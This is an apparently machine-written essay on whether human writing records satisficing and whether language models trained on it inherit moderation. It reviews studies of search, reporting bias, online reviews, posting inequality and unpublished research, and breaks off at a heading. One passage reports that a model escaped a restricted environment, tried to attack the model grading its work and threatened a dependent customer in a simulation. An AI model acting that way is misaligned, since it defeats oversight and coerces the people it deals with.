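# Whether Human-Written Text Records Satisficing Behavior

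## Satisficing, text prediction and the argument that joins them

Satisficing means taking the first option that is good enough and ending the search. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the idea in the 1950s as an alternative to the model of choice then standard in economics, in which a person compares every option and picks the best. The threshold at which an option counts as good enough is the chooser's aspiration level. Maximizing means choosing whatever scores highest on some measure, without any such threshold.

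The idea of satisficing has since been used in debates about artificial intelligence. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that maximize, which would keep pursuing more of their goal at everyone else's expense. One hopeful reply is that developers train today's language models to predict human writing, and since people mostly settle for good enough, the models may learn the same moderation. This reply works only if writing is a fair record of how people behave.

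### Simon's model and three flat hunters

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) noted that the standard theory requires a chooser to attach a value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and, in the usual version, know how probable each one is. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could, in choices of any complexity. He proposed a much simpler scheme, in which the chooser classes outcomes as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. His example was a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and has to answer each offer before the next arrives.

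Suppose someone looking for a flat can view ten, one a day, and would score them in this order: 55, 62, 48, 71, 66, 90, 58, 74, 69, 81. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 70 rejects the first three and signs for the fourth. A maximizer views all ten and then takes the sixth, which scores 90. The satisficer gives up 19 points but saves six days. If the 90-point flat had come second, both would have chosen it, and an observer could not have told from that choice which rule either had followed.

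In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, which almost guarantees that the search ends. A flat hunter who started at 95 would lower the level after enough disappointments. The hunter can also set several levels at once, such as a maximum rent, a maximum commute and a minimum number of rooms. The hunter then takes the first flat that meets all of them, without working out how many minutes of commuting a spare room is worth. A maximizer needs that figure because ranking ten flats requires a single scale.

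Simon's follow-up paper of 1956 shifted the focus from the chooser to the environment. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. How well a crude rule works depends on the options the environment offers, so an aspiration level of 70 works well in a city with many decent flats.

Someone who satisfices searches until an option meets their aspiration level, which can be very hard work if that level is high. People can also end up with less than the best through error or laziness. A flat hunter who views all ten flats, means to take the best one and misjudges it has made an error. One who finds viewings tiresome, looks at only two and takes the nicer, whatever its quality, is being lazy.

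Maximizing is much harder to distinguish from satisficing when the maximizer accounts for the effort of searching. Suppose a third hunter knows that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and counts the time and trouble of each viewing as a loss of 4.5 points. With a flat of score *t* in hand, one more viewing brings an expected gain of (100 − *t*)²/200, which equals 4.5 when *t* is 70. This hunter therefore maximizes by stopping at the first flat above 70, and takes the fourth flat, just as the satisficer does. The two behave differently only when conditions change. If viewings become easier, so that each counts as a loss of 2 points, the maximizer raises the threshold to 80 at once, while the satisficer's threshold shifts only with experience of what is on offer.

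Simon himself worked out the optimal rule for the house seller in an appendix. Each day, the seller should set the acceptance price equal to what they can expect to get if the house doesn't sell that day. To compute that price, the seller needs nearly complete knowledge of the offers still to come. A seller without that knowledge will start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. Simon thought this was the sort of rationality people actually achieve.

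### Three things that moderation can mean

In the hopeful reply, "moderation" can mean three different things. It can mean stopping at an option that is good enough, which is what Simon studied. It can also mean having limited goals, or keeping within rules while pursuing a goal.

Satisficing is different from following rules and from having limited goals. A burglar who tries the doors along a street and enters by the first unlocked one is satisficing but breaking the law. A sprinter who trains for years to take another hundredth of a second off a record, and refuses drugs, follows the rules but treats no time as good enough. A hermit who wants only a hut and a garden has limited goals but may still spend months finding the best site for the hut.

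People who fear powerful AI mostly fear that it will have unlimited goals and disregard rules. Satisficing, or stopping at good enough, offers some protection, since a system content with a fixed amount of something has less reason to take everything there is. But a general who adopts the first workable plan for conquering a continent is also satisficing. So even if people satisfice, it would take separate evidence to show that they, or models trained on their writing, limit their goals and respect rules.

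### How people choose when researchers can watch the search

Final choices reveal little about stopping rules, as the flat hunters show, so researchers have had to observe the search itself. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) gives two predictions. If people satisfice, the option they choose should be the last one they looked at, unless they looked at all of them. The value of the best option so far should also predict whether they keep searching.

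The cleanest test is a laboratory experiment in *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011). New York University students chose among amounts of money written out in words as chains of additions and subtractions. The largest amount is indisputably the best option, but finding it takes effort. In the plain version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit and missed the best option almost 38 percent of the time. The error rate rose from about 7 percent with ten simple options to 65 percent with forty complicated ones.

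A second version, with 76 students, recorded how they searched. Students could change their selection at any time within two minutes, and the experimenters paid them for whatever option they had selected at a random moment they couldn't predict. This gave students a reason to keep the best option found so far selected, so their clicks recorded the search. Sixty-eight of them behaved as if they were going through the options one by one, switching mostly from worse to better. A fixed threshold for each type of task then described about 86 percent of their decisions to stop or go on when the sums were simple and 78 percent when they were complicated, compared with 50 percent if stopping had been arbitrary.

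Caplin and colleagues also tested alternative explanations. A model in which students examine every option but miscalculate needed very large errors to fit at all, and it still predicted better results in the large, complicated sets than the students achieved. A model in which students maximize under search costs also fitted badly. Caplin and colleagues derive that the optimal threshold depends on the cost of searching and not on the number of options, yet the students' estimated thresholds rose with the number of options, from about $9.50 with ten simple sums to $15.50 with forty. In the version with the random cut-off, an optimal searcher would also lower the threshold over time, and the students showed no sign of doing so. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people use a rule of thumb that does adequately in many settings and do not tune it to each one. The students were playing for modest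 sums, and the threshold rule fitted a few of them very poorly, but the experiment is still very direct evidence for Simon's mechanism.

Both of Dean's predictions failed in a study of ordinary shopping, *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing* (De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest, 2012). It used the browsing records of some 150,000 internet users from 2002 and 2004, which contained more than 15,000 purchases from online bookstores. Buyers visited very few shops, as satisficers might, with an average of 1.2 in 2002 and 1.3 in 2004. But among buyers who visited two or more shops on the day of purchase, 38 percent went back to an earlier one, and in 42 percent of those cases they had not yet tried every shop they knew. Finding a good price also did not make buyers noticeably more likely to stop searching. The first shop had the lower (or an equal) price for 64 percent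 of the buyers who stopped there and for 62 percent of those who went on to a second, a difference well within chance.

De los Santos and colleagues concluded that buyers more or less decide in advance how many shops to visit. On that reading, searches were short because of habit or loyalty to Amazon, which made about two thirds of the sales. The fact that some buyers went back to earlier shops is weaker evidence against Simon than it looks, because a buyer whose aspiration level falls during the search can return to an offer that had seemed too expensive. In *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, van Baal (2026) observed this sort of adjustment in an online experiment with 428 people and 3,424 simulated shopping situations. For every euro by which the lowest price seen so far exceeded what a person had been willing to pay, that willingness rose by about 35 cents,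 and for every euro by which it fell short, willingness dropped by about 78 cents. The more serious problem for Simon is that the prices buyers found were not linked to when they stopped searching. Satisficers could produce this pattern only if their aspiration levels allowed nearly any price, and prices for the same book did not differ much between shops.

Sellers supply the strongest field evidence. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, followed the asking prices of two BMW models on Germany's main used-car site for 15 months, tracing 628 dealers and 16,356 cars. The typical dealer started near the middle of the price range for identical cars, then cut the price by around 3 percent about once a month until the car sold. Simon's appendix describes almost exactly this behavior for a house seller without perfect information. Cuts made up 97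 percent of all price changes. Of 55 dealers interviewed, 88 percent said they review prices at fixed intervals.

The finding that 97 percent of dealers price by aspiration level should be discounted slightly, because it includes 117 dealers, 19 percent of the total, who set one price and never changed it, though they sold only 3 percent of the cars. The purpose of the rule matters more for the argument about AI, because these dealers settle for a good enough price with each buyer while trying to make as much money as they can. Artinger and Gigerenzer describe the rule as a way of searching for the best price in a market that nobody can calculate, and they found first evidence that it can earn more than the textbook equilibrium strategy.

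Chess is a clearer example of people satisficing while trying hard to win. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022) tested both kinds of model on hundreds of millions of moves by highly experienced players and found that the moves fitted satisficing and contradicted maximization. Simon had already used chess to show why a full search is hopeless. Sixteen moves from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ variations, but a player who looks only for a clearly good line can manage by examining fewer than a hundred.

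People do try to get the best option when there are only a few and all are easy to see. Students facing ten simple sums found the top one in 93 percent of rounds, and 98.5 percent of the purchases in van Baal's experiment were at the lowest price the buyer had seen. In an eye-tracking study of choice under time pressure, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) found that people were quite good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and that they decided when to stop looking by a mix of satisficing and optimal search. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) report in their survey, *Satisficing*, that settling for good enough is typically inferior to optimizing when the probabilities are known but can be highly effective when they are not.

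"People mostly satisfice" is a reasonable summary of how people search through many options that are hard to compare. It is doubtful for routine purchases and false for small and simple choices, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how much people want.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers assemble a collection of text, called a corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model uses the preceding text, called the context, to assign a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, over trillions of tokens, to reduce the average penalty.

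That penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If writers who begin "The fourth flat was good enough, so we" continue with "took" seven times in ten, the best possible prediction for "took" is 70 percent. What flat hunters do away from the page enters only through what somebody wrote. (Predicting a writer is also a different task from imitating one, a distinction that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has pressed.)

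This stage produces a base model. To generate text, developers sample the next token from the model's predicted probabilities, add it to the context and repeat. A base model has no settled character. It continues the opening of a tenants' forum thread with tenants' complaints, and the opening of a thriller with more of the thriller.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers can train the model further on examples of good answers. They can have people or other models compare pairs of answers, then shift the model toward the preferred kind. They can also set it tasks with an automatic check, such as code that must pass a set of tests, and reinforce whatever earned the reward.

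Training on examples is still text prediction, on a much smaller and more carefully chosen corpus. Training on rewards differs because it makes high-scoring behavior more likely, whether or not any human ever wrote or did anything like it. The training procedure has no threshold for a satisfactory pass rate, even though a pass-or-fail test resembles Simon's division of outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

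### The argument in four premises

With these pieces in place, the hopeful reply runs as follows.

1. People mostly satisfice.
2. Text records what people do.
3. A text predictor absorbs what text records.
4. What the predictor absorbs survives later training.

If all four premises hold, an AI system developed from a text predictor should tend to settle for good enough. The argument fails if any premise is false or if "moderation" changes meaning along the way. The meaning can easily shift from shoppers who stop searching to machines that respect limits.

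Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* makes a closely related argument. It contrasts the systems developers have built with the paperclip maximizer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. It argues that because these systems imitate human output on a vast scale, they absorb human values from the written record before anyone tries to instill them. Language is full of norms: a promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a response, and an excuse concedes the standard the speaker failed to meet. A model cannot predict such exchanges well without learning how they work. On this view, post-training mostly selects from what the model has already learned.

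That amounts to a defense of the third and fourth premises, but for norms instead of stopping rules. Cosmos Institute does not claim that people satisfice or that models inherit satisficing. It expects models to inherit the whole range of human behavior, good and bad, and it discusses some bad cases at length. Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos model described the model breaking out of a restricted environment, trying to attack another model that was grading its work, and, in a business simulation, threatening to cut off a dependent customer's supply to control prices. The essay treats these as recognizably human corner-cutting and hard bargaining. That may well be right, but then a human inheritance includes a good deal of immoderate conduct, and the rule-keeping kind of moderation fails in these cases.

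For the fourth premise, Cosmos Institute cites a 2024 study in which models drifted back toward their pre-training behavior once later training signals were removed or contradicted. This supports the idea that the base survives later training, though it is less clear that it would survive long training on rewards, which favors whatever scores well. Cosmos Institute also names results that would count against its view, including base models whose tendency toward human behavior did not vary with the framing of the prompt, and post-training that worked just as well on an agent that had never learned from anything human. It grants that a model can represent norms without being subject to them, just as an actor can play saints and villains equally well without being a saint.

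The second premise gets the least defense, and Cosmos Institute concedes in passing that what a model inherits depends on the makeup of the corpus. The main objection is that text is a selected record, and the selection may favor behavior that must be rare for the argument to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 flat hunters satisfice and 100 maximize by viewing every flat on the market. Taking the first decent flat makes a dull story, so perhaps 1 in 100 of the satisficers writes about it, compared with 1 in 5 of the maximizers. A predictor trained on those accounts would get 20 examples of maximizing and 9 of satisficing, even though satisficers outnumber maximizers nine to one.

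Reporting bias, the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it, is the first stage of selection. Editors then cut and polish, novelists invent characters, and developers filter what remains before training on it. Even a complete and honest record of choices would not be enough to identify satisficing, because it would not show how each search ended. Someone who writes "We took the flat on the corner" may have stopped at the first acceptable flat or searched for the best one. Caplin and colleagues needed a special payment scheme to observe satisficing.

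Selection may not affect all three kinds of moderation in the same way. People rarely write about an uneventful decision to stop looking. They write down many rules in order to enforce them, and they fill biographies with large ambitions. A corpus could therefore under-report stopping at good enough and exaggerate how much people want, yet still contain many rules about what nobody may do to get it.

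## What people write down and what they leave out

Reporting bias starts when people decide what is worth mentioning, before anyone edits or publishes anything. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation follow a maxim of quantity, giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. A woman who tells a friend that she has found a flat doesn't add that it has a door, because her friend can assume that. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) add a second pressure, the wish to be interesting. People keep talking about some subjects because they hold attention, however rare they are in life.

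Because of these pressures, Gordon and Van Durme expect people to mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two, and that a pencil is blue but not that it is yellow. People also report unsurprising facts if they care about them. A report on a forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed even if it surprises nobody, but will leave out what happened to the chipmunks. Rarity alone isn't enough, since hardly anyone reports a scratch on the left bicep.

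On this account, big choices should leave some record even when the chooser does nothing unusual, and people do write about buying a house. Small choices, such as which café to sit in or which brand of rice to buy, are the most likely to go unrecorded, and they account for most of the choices people make.

Listeners seem to know that speakers choose what to mention. In *This better be interesting*, Rohde, Hoek and colleagues (2022) gave 90 people short passages and had them choose between two numbers. In one example, about a man called Liam and his neighbor Rebecca, people chose how many T-shirts Liam might own: 21, which was close to the average guess in an earlier test, or 29, which was well above it. People leaned toward the ordinary number when the passage reported what Rebecca thinks, but split about evenly when it reported what she announced. A second experiment, with 103 people, found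 a similar difference between passages in which Rebecca was answering a question and passages in which she spoke unprompted.

People also expected less typical content when the speaker had a large audience. These experiments measure what people expect to hear, which may not match what speakers say. Still, much public writing is unprompted and meant for a large audience, the conditions in which people expected the least typical content.

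### Counting mentions on the web

Gordon and Van Durme tested the idea with Google's phrase counts for about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "exhaled" | 168,985 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |
| "won the academy award" | 15,098 | "nominated for the academy award" | 4,551 |

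"Murdered" is about 17 times as common as "exhaled", although people exhale around 20,000 times a day and most never kill anyone. Most races have more losers than winners, but "won the race" outnumbers "lost the race" by six to one. The embarrassment of losing might explain some of that gap, but phrases without the stigma, such as "ran in the race" and "entered the race", occur only 22,512 times in total.

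Nobody knows exactly how often most of the events in these comparisons happen, but the US government counts travel accidents. In 2006 it recorded about 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes. The web text contained about 1.7 million mentions of car crashes and 604,000 of plane crashes, or two mentions for every five car crashes and more than 7,000 for every plane crash. These ratios are rough because the text also covers other years and countries, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

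Raw phrase counts have serious limits. For example, "was late" also occurs in "it was late in the evening", which has nothing to do with punctuality. Gordon and Van Durme partly address this with Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims about the world. Knext extracted the claim that a person may be late 31,168 times and the claim that a person may be on time 14 times. This ratio looks even more lopsided than the raw counts, but they warn that Knext's filters add some distortion.

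Both counts would also miss somebody who was on time, since they may have just written "I got there at nine". A single murder can produce thousands of mentions, many of the murders in text happen in novels, and a phrase count includes "he was never murdered" as one more case. The counts are good evidence that how often something is mentioned doesn't match how often it happens, but they don't reliably show how large the distortion is for any particular kind of behavior.

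They also include nothing about how people choose. A test of satisficing would have to compare how often people write phrases such as "took the first one we saw" and "compared all of them" with a record of how often people do each.

### Reviews and the missing middle

Online reviews come closest to such a test, because researchers can sometimes find out what customers who didn't post a review thought. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) covers more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, the majority of reviews were at the positive end of the scale, with some at the negative end and few in the middle. *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) reports that about two thirds of reviews are extreme on sites where buyers and sellers don't rate each other.

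That pattern may arise because people with middling experiences kept quiet, or because most experiences really are very good or very bad. Schoenmueller and colleagues tested this in several ways, and Brandes and colleagues describe two of the results. People gave less extreme ratings when they had to review their most recent purchase than when they could pick any past purchase. Customers who review a lot, and so are presumably less choosy about what they review, also post more moderate ratings.

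The most direct evidence comes from a group of more than 4,000 hotels. For *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, Karaman (2021) obtained the private 1-to-10 satisfaction ratings of 389,789 guests and any public reviews they later wrote. The group had invited a random quarter of these guests to post a review on its website. The rest could still post one, but had to go to the website unprompted.

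Guests who privately gave a 7 or an 8 made up 30 percent of customers but a smaller share of the people who posted without an invitation. Guests who gave a 7 appeared in that group at about half their share of all customers, and those who gave an 8 at about 60 percent of theirs. Karaman's estimates imply that the chance of posting unprompted was roughly 1 in 440 for a guest who gave a 7, about 1 in 165 for one who gave a 10, and about 1 in 70 for one who gave a 1.

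An invitation made everyone far more likely to post, and the proportional increase was largest among guests who gave middling ratings. By the same estimates, about 37 percent of guests who gave a 7 posted when invited, compared with about 60 percent of those who gave a 1 or a 10, so the invitation reduced the bias a great deal but did not remove it. The average rating would not have revealed this, because invited and uninvited reviewers overstated average satisfaction equally, even though the spread of their ratings was quite different.

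Karaman's sample includes only loyalty program members who answered the hotel group's survey, and only about 2 percent of guests answered it. If guests with unremarkable stays were also more likely to ignore the survey, reviews underrepresent those stays even more than these figures suggest.

The usual explanation for why people with middling experiences stay silent is that they get less out of telling anyone. Brandes and colleagues propose instead that many of them would write a review but forget, or let other tasks push it off their list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every guest who still intends to write has a 5 percent chance of doing so each day. Among those who don't write that day, 5 percent of guests with extreme stays give up on the idea, compared with 20 percent of guests with moderate stays. About 51 percent of the guests with extreme stays would eventually post, compared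 with 21 percent of those with moderate stays.

A field experiment by Brandes and colleagues with a European travel site supports this. They varied how soon after a trip customers received a reminder email, then compared people who had received it with people who had not, the same number of days after travel. Reminded customers wrote 10 percent fewer extreme reviews. Under their model, reminders would have increased extreme reviews if people with middling experiences simply cared less about posting. Other studies also find that rewards matter, including an Airbnb experiment in which a $25 coupon made reviews less extreme than a reminder alone, so both explanations are probably partly right.

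People may leave satisficing out of their writing more because they forget it than because they hide it. Somebody who buys the first decent kettle in the shop has no reason to hide how they chose it, and would probably tell anyone who asked, but they forget the choice too soon to write about it.

But a rating measures how pleased somebody was with a choice, not how they made it. A traveler with modest requirements may book the first hotel that meets them, love it and give it a 10. Another may compare forty hotels, pick the best and give it a 7 because the pillows were thin. Reviews are strong evidence that people under-report middling experiences, but they are only suggestive about good-enough decisions.

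### Who does the writing

Selection also affects whose writing is recorded, because many people write little or nothing in public. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, draws on a survey of 7,533 adults and found that 49 percent of adult social media users actively post, share or comment, down from 61 percent in 2024. Ofcom changed its methods in between, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

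People who do write contribute very unequal amounts. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analyzed 260 million comments by 6.2 million users of Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform, from 2008 to 2020. The most active 10 percent of commenters wrote 50 percent of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15 percent. The imbalance was greatest for political news and for the most popular stories, and it rose sharply during presidential elections.

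Other platforms show similar concentration. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the top 1 percent of contributors to Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, account for 28 percent of the activity and the top 10 percent for 58 percent. Online political content may be even more concentrated. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that 10 percent of users produce over 90 percent of it. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) found that a small fraction of users received most of the attention on every platform in the study, regardless of size, topic or rules.

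According to a well-known rule of thumb, 90 percent of users only read, 9 percent contribute occasionally and 1 percent produce most of the content. Kim and Noh point out that nobody has tested this rule rigorously. Their figures can't confirm or refute it because they exclude people who read the news without commenting.

People who write a lot behave differently from everyone else, at least in politics, and this can bias the record. For *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021) collected nearly 6.5 million Facebook comments on 11,305 news articles. They then had a nationally representative sample of Americans, including people who would never normally comment, write comments on some of the same articles. The real Facebook comments were far more toxic (rude, insulting or abusive) than the sample's.

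Selection probably doesn't explain that whole gap, because Facebook users see what others have posted, and Kim, Guess and colleagues also found that people write more toxic comments after reading toxic ones. But frequent commenters wrote more toxic comments than other people even when the researchers gave everyone the same task, so it clearly matters who chooses to write.

Readers tend to mistake the volume of harmful content for the number of people who post it. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, compared public beliefs with data from Reddit. Over 18 months, 3.1 percent of active accounts posted a severely toxic comment, and those accounts produced 33 percent of all content, toxic or not. Americans guessed that about 41 percent of accounts had posted such a comment. But in the first of three surveys, they estimated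 these accounts' share of all content nearly correctly, at 38 percent.

The 3.1 percent figure depends heavily on the definition of severe toxicity. A comment counts as severely toxic if a classifier predicts that nine out of ten people would see it that way. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to five out of ten, the share of accounts rose to 33 percent. Some of the link between toxicity and volume is also automatic, because an account with thousands of comments has many more chances to post at least one that meets the threshold.

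In 2024, Robertson and co-authors compared this distortion to a funhouse mirror. One of them, the New York University psychologist Jay Van Bavel, explained in a PBS interview that people with extreme ideologies post by far the most political content, so anyone scrolling through it gets the wrong idea of what the average person believes (Yang, Young and Vela, *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*). Van Bavel's *Inside the Funhouse Mirror* (2026) likewise describes political expression on social media as far more extreme than what most people privately believe. A text predictor trained on such posts would have a similar problem, because it learns from the number of posts expressing a view, not the number of people who hold it.

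It's less clear how much of this applies to moderation. Insults and abuse are evidence about whether people keep within rules, and extreme politics may be related to how much people want, but neither is much evidence about when people stop searching. These studies did not look at whether prolific posters visit more flats or compare more kettles than other people. People who comment on everything in the news may just be angrier than most, but heavy reviewers improve the record because they eventually review the merely adequate products too. Columbia Business School, summarizing the research by Schoenmueller and colleagues, describes people who review many products as more representative of consumers in general.

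### How routine behavior gets into text anyway

Defenders of the optimistic argument can reasonably reply that writers reveal facts about ordinary life even when they don't set out to describe it. Gordon and Van Durme list several ways this happens. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. A writer who mentions that a tree had no branches implies that most trees have them. Each sentence describes something unusual but makes sense only against a background of what is normal.

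Complaints about broken routines are especially informative. Gordon and Schubert (2012), in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, worked from sentences such as "Bob hasn't slept in two days". People write this because two days is a long time to go without sleep, and hardly anyone would write that Bob hasn't slept in two hours. We can therefore infer from the sentence that people normally sleep at least once a day, which almost nobody states.

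Gordon and Schubert turned this into a procedure. They searched newspapers, blogs, Wikipedia and old books for three kinds of phrases about everyday activities: complaints that something hadn't happened for a while, mentions of the last or next time it would happen, and direct statements of frequency such as "every week". Their program assigned each activity a rough frequency, from several times a day to several times a decade. Because people exaggerate, the program favored shorter intervals. For example, if some writers said they hadn't slept for days and others said they hadn't slept for years, it chose days.

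Two judges rated 200 of the results from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree), averaging 2.45 and 2.46. Labeling every activity "daily" did worse, at 3.06 and 3.51. Gordon and Schubert call their accuracy good, which seems generous for scores about halfway between mild agreement and "unsure". The judges also thought that 30 of 100 activities the program had filtered out as irregular could reasonably count as regular. Still, a few hand-written patterns recovered a fair amount of information that writers had never meant to give, and larger language models may recover more.

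The same kind of sentence can reveal how people choose. "I went to nine shops for a lamp, which is ridiculous" implies that most people would have stopped sooner. "Just popping out for milk" implies that the speaker won't compare milk from different dairies. A tenant who complains that a partner "has to see every flat in the city" treats such a thorough search as a fault.

Some kinds of writing record routine more directly. Samuel Pepys, who kept a diary in London in the 1660s, noted what he ate, when he went to the office and, repeatedly, that he went to bed. A diarist writes because the day has ended, whether or not anything has happened. A diary is therefore a little like Rebecca's answer when somebody asks her about Liam's T-shirts, or a hotel review that follows an invitation. A regular prompt draws out material that people wouldn't volunteer. Diarists still choose what to include, and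 few list the cafés they walked past.

Forum advice is also prompted by somebody's question. A person who has spent two weeks comparing washing machines asks strangers which to buy, and someone replies, "Any of those will be fine, get the cheapest one that fits and stop reading reviews." The person replying explicitly recommends satisficing, with an aspiration level and an instruction to end the search. But the person asking wasn't satisficing. People who bought the first machine that fitted had no reason to start the thread, so such a forum will contain far more deliberation over washing machines than takes place in most households.

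What people write also reflects what they think is normal or proper, which may differ from what they do. "We only looked at one flat, I know, I know" appears to describe satisficing, but the apology suggests the writer thinks sensible people look at several. A reader could learn from it that people satisfice, that they feel they shouldn't, or both. Sentences like this don't show whether a search ended because something was good enough.

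Written text gives much clearer evidence that people follow rules than that they stop when they have enough. "He pushed in front of me" makes sense only if other people were queuing, so even if every record were a complaint about queue-jumpers, there would be plenty of evidence that most people wait their turn. But when somebody writes that a colleague turned down a promotion, it is worth mentioning because people usually accept, so the natural inference is that most people want more. The colleague who was happy in the same job for thirty years, and whom nobody thought to promote, may not appear in the record at all.

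## Edited and professional writing

People who write for publication choose what to mention, like everyone else, but they also revise, and revision removes most signs of how they worked. The biologist Peter Medawar complained about this in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964). He meant that a paper may misrepresent the thinking that led to the work, not that its facts are wrong. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to learn about satisficing from text, because a stopping rule is part of that thinking.

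### The errors behind TeX

Most authors throw away their failed attempts, so outsiders can rarely compare a finished work with the process behind it. But for ten years Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, logged the changes he made to TeX, his program for typesetting books. The log has more than 850 entries and appears in full in *The Errors of TEX* (1989).

Knuth began designing TeX in May 1977 and expected to finish within a sabbatical year. He thought his specification was quite complete, but when he started to write the code he found a loose end about every 15 minutes. Debugging began in March 1978 and took 18 days, during which he logged 237 errors. On the ninth day he discovered that his method for aligning tables was wrong, and he needed two days to find another. By August 1979 the log had 420 entries and he felt that TeX was essentially complete. He later rewrote the program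 from scratch and published the new version in a five-volume set in 1986.

TeX's published program omits much of the work behind it, as the history of one formula shows. TeX gives every possible line of a paragraph a number of demerits, then picks the line breaks with the lowest total. The demerits depend on *b*, which measures how loose or tight the spacing is, and *p*, a penalty for breaking at an awkward place such as a hyphen. Knuth started with (*b* + *p*)² and soon changed it to (1 + *b* + *p*)². About four years later he noticed that this formula could prefer the uglier of two results. For example, a line with *b* = 50 and *p* = 100 followed by a perfect line scored 22,802. A line with *b* = 0 and *p* = 100 followed by one with *b* = 100 and *p* = 0 looks much worse but scored 20,402. Knuth switched to (1 + *b*)² + *p*², which gives the first pair 12,602 and the second 20,202, so TeX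 now picks the better-looking pair.

A reader of the finished program sees only the last formula. They can infer that it works well and that its author cared about spacing, but they can't tell that two others came before it. They also can't tell whether Knuth compared dozens of candidates or kept each formula until it proved unsatisfactory. Judging by the log, he probably kept each one until it proved unsatisfactory, which is much closer to satisficing. Finished text does sometimes show that a part was hard to write. Knuth found most of the conditions in one short series of logical tests only with great difficulty, and he warns readers of the program to "think thrice before daring to make any changes here".

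Knuth set out to publish his mistakes, but even his log leaves out the dull ones. He did not record typing mistakes that the computer caught, most corrections to his comments, or anything he fixed while first debugging the new version.

Publication also changed the program itself, because the prospect of readers raised Knuth's aspiration level. He found that writing a manual was an ideal incentive to improve TeX, since an author discovers and removes glitches they can't justify in print. He wrote the first manual in 21 days and spent about a year on its replacement, which he wanted to meet much higher standards.

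### Studies that nobody wrote up

Sometimes a whole project goes unpublished. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a list of projects made before the results were known. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found such a list in a US program that runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The program's reviewers approve each proposal in advance, so even the unpublished studies had met a decent standard.

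Franco and colleagues followed 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers from each experiment and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the study's hypotheses, null if they supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

| Result | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published | Total |
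|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |

Researchers never wrote up 65 percent of the null results, compared with 12 percent of the mixed results and 4 percent of the strong ones. Once written up, null results were published about as often as the others, at 59 percent compared with 56 percent for mixed results and 64 percent for strong ones. Only 17 null results were written up, so the study could easily have missed a moderate bias among editors, but most of the selection clearly happened before any editor saw a paper.

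Editors still had an indirect influence. Of 26 researchers who explained in detail why they hadn't written up a null result, 15 said they believed such results had no chance of publication. Nine had given the study lower priority and turned to other projects. The other two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

This selection makes researchers' ideas look more successful than they are, since null results made up 22 percent of the studies but only 9 percent of the published ones. It doesn't make researchers look like satisficers or maximizers, because either can produce a strong result. The usual significance test works like an aspiration level. By convention, a result passes if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5 percent of the time. A researcher who tries one analysis after another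 and reports the first that passes is satisficing and also breaking the rules of honest statistics, but the published paper would show neither.

Franco and colleagues took a reasonable shortcut of their own by classifying each result as its authors had described it, without reanalyzing the data. In their article, they justify this purely on principle, saying that outsiders can't easily tell which analyses the authors had planned and that the authors' own view of a result decides whether they write it up. In slides for a talk on the same work, they add that they "did not have time to 'fish'" through the data and were less motivated to do so. The shortcut was good enough, since they calculate that even an unrealistic number of misclassified studies would not overturn the finding.

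### Where professionals admit to settling

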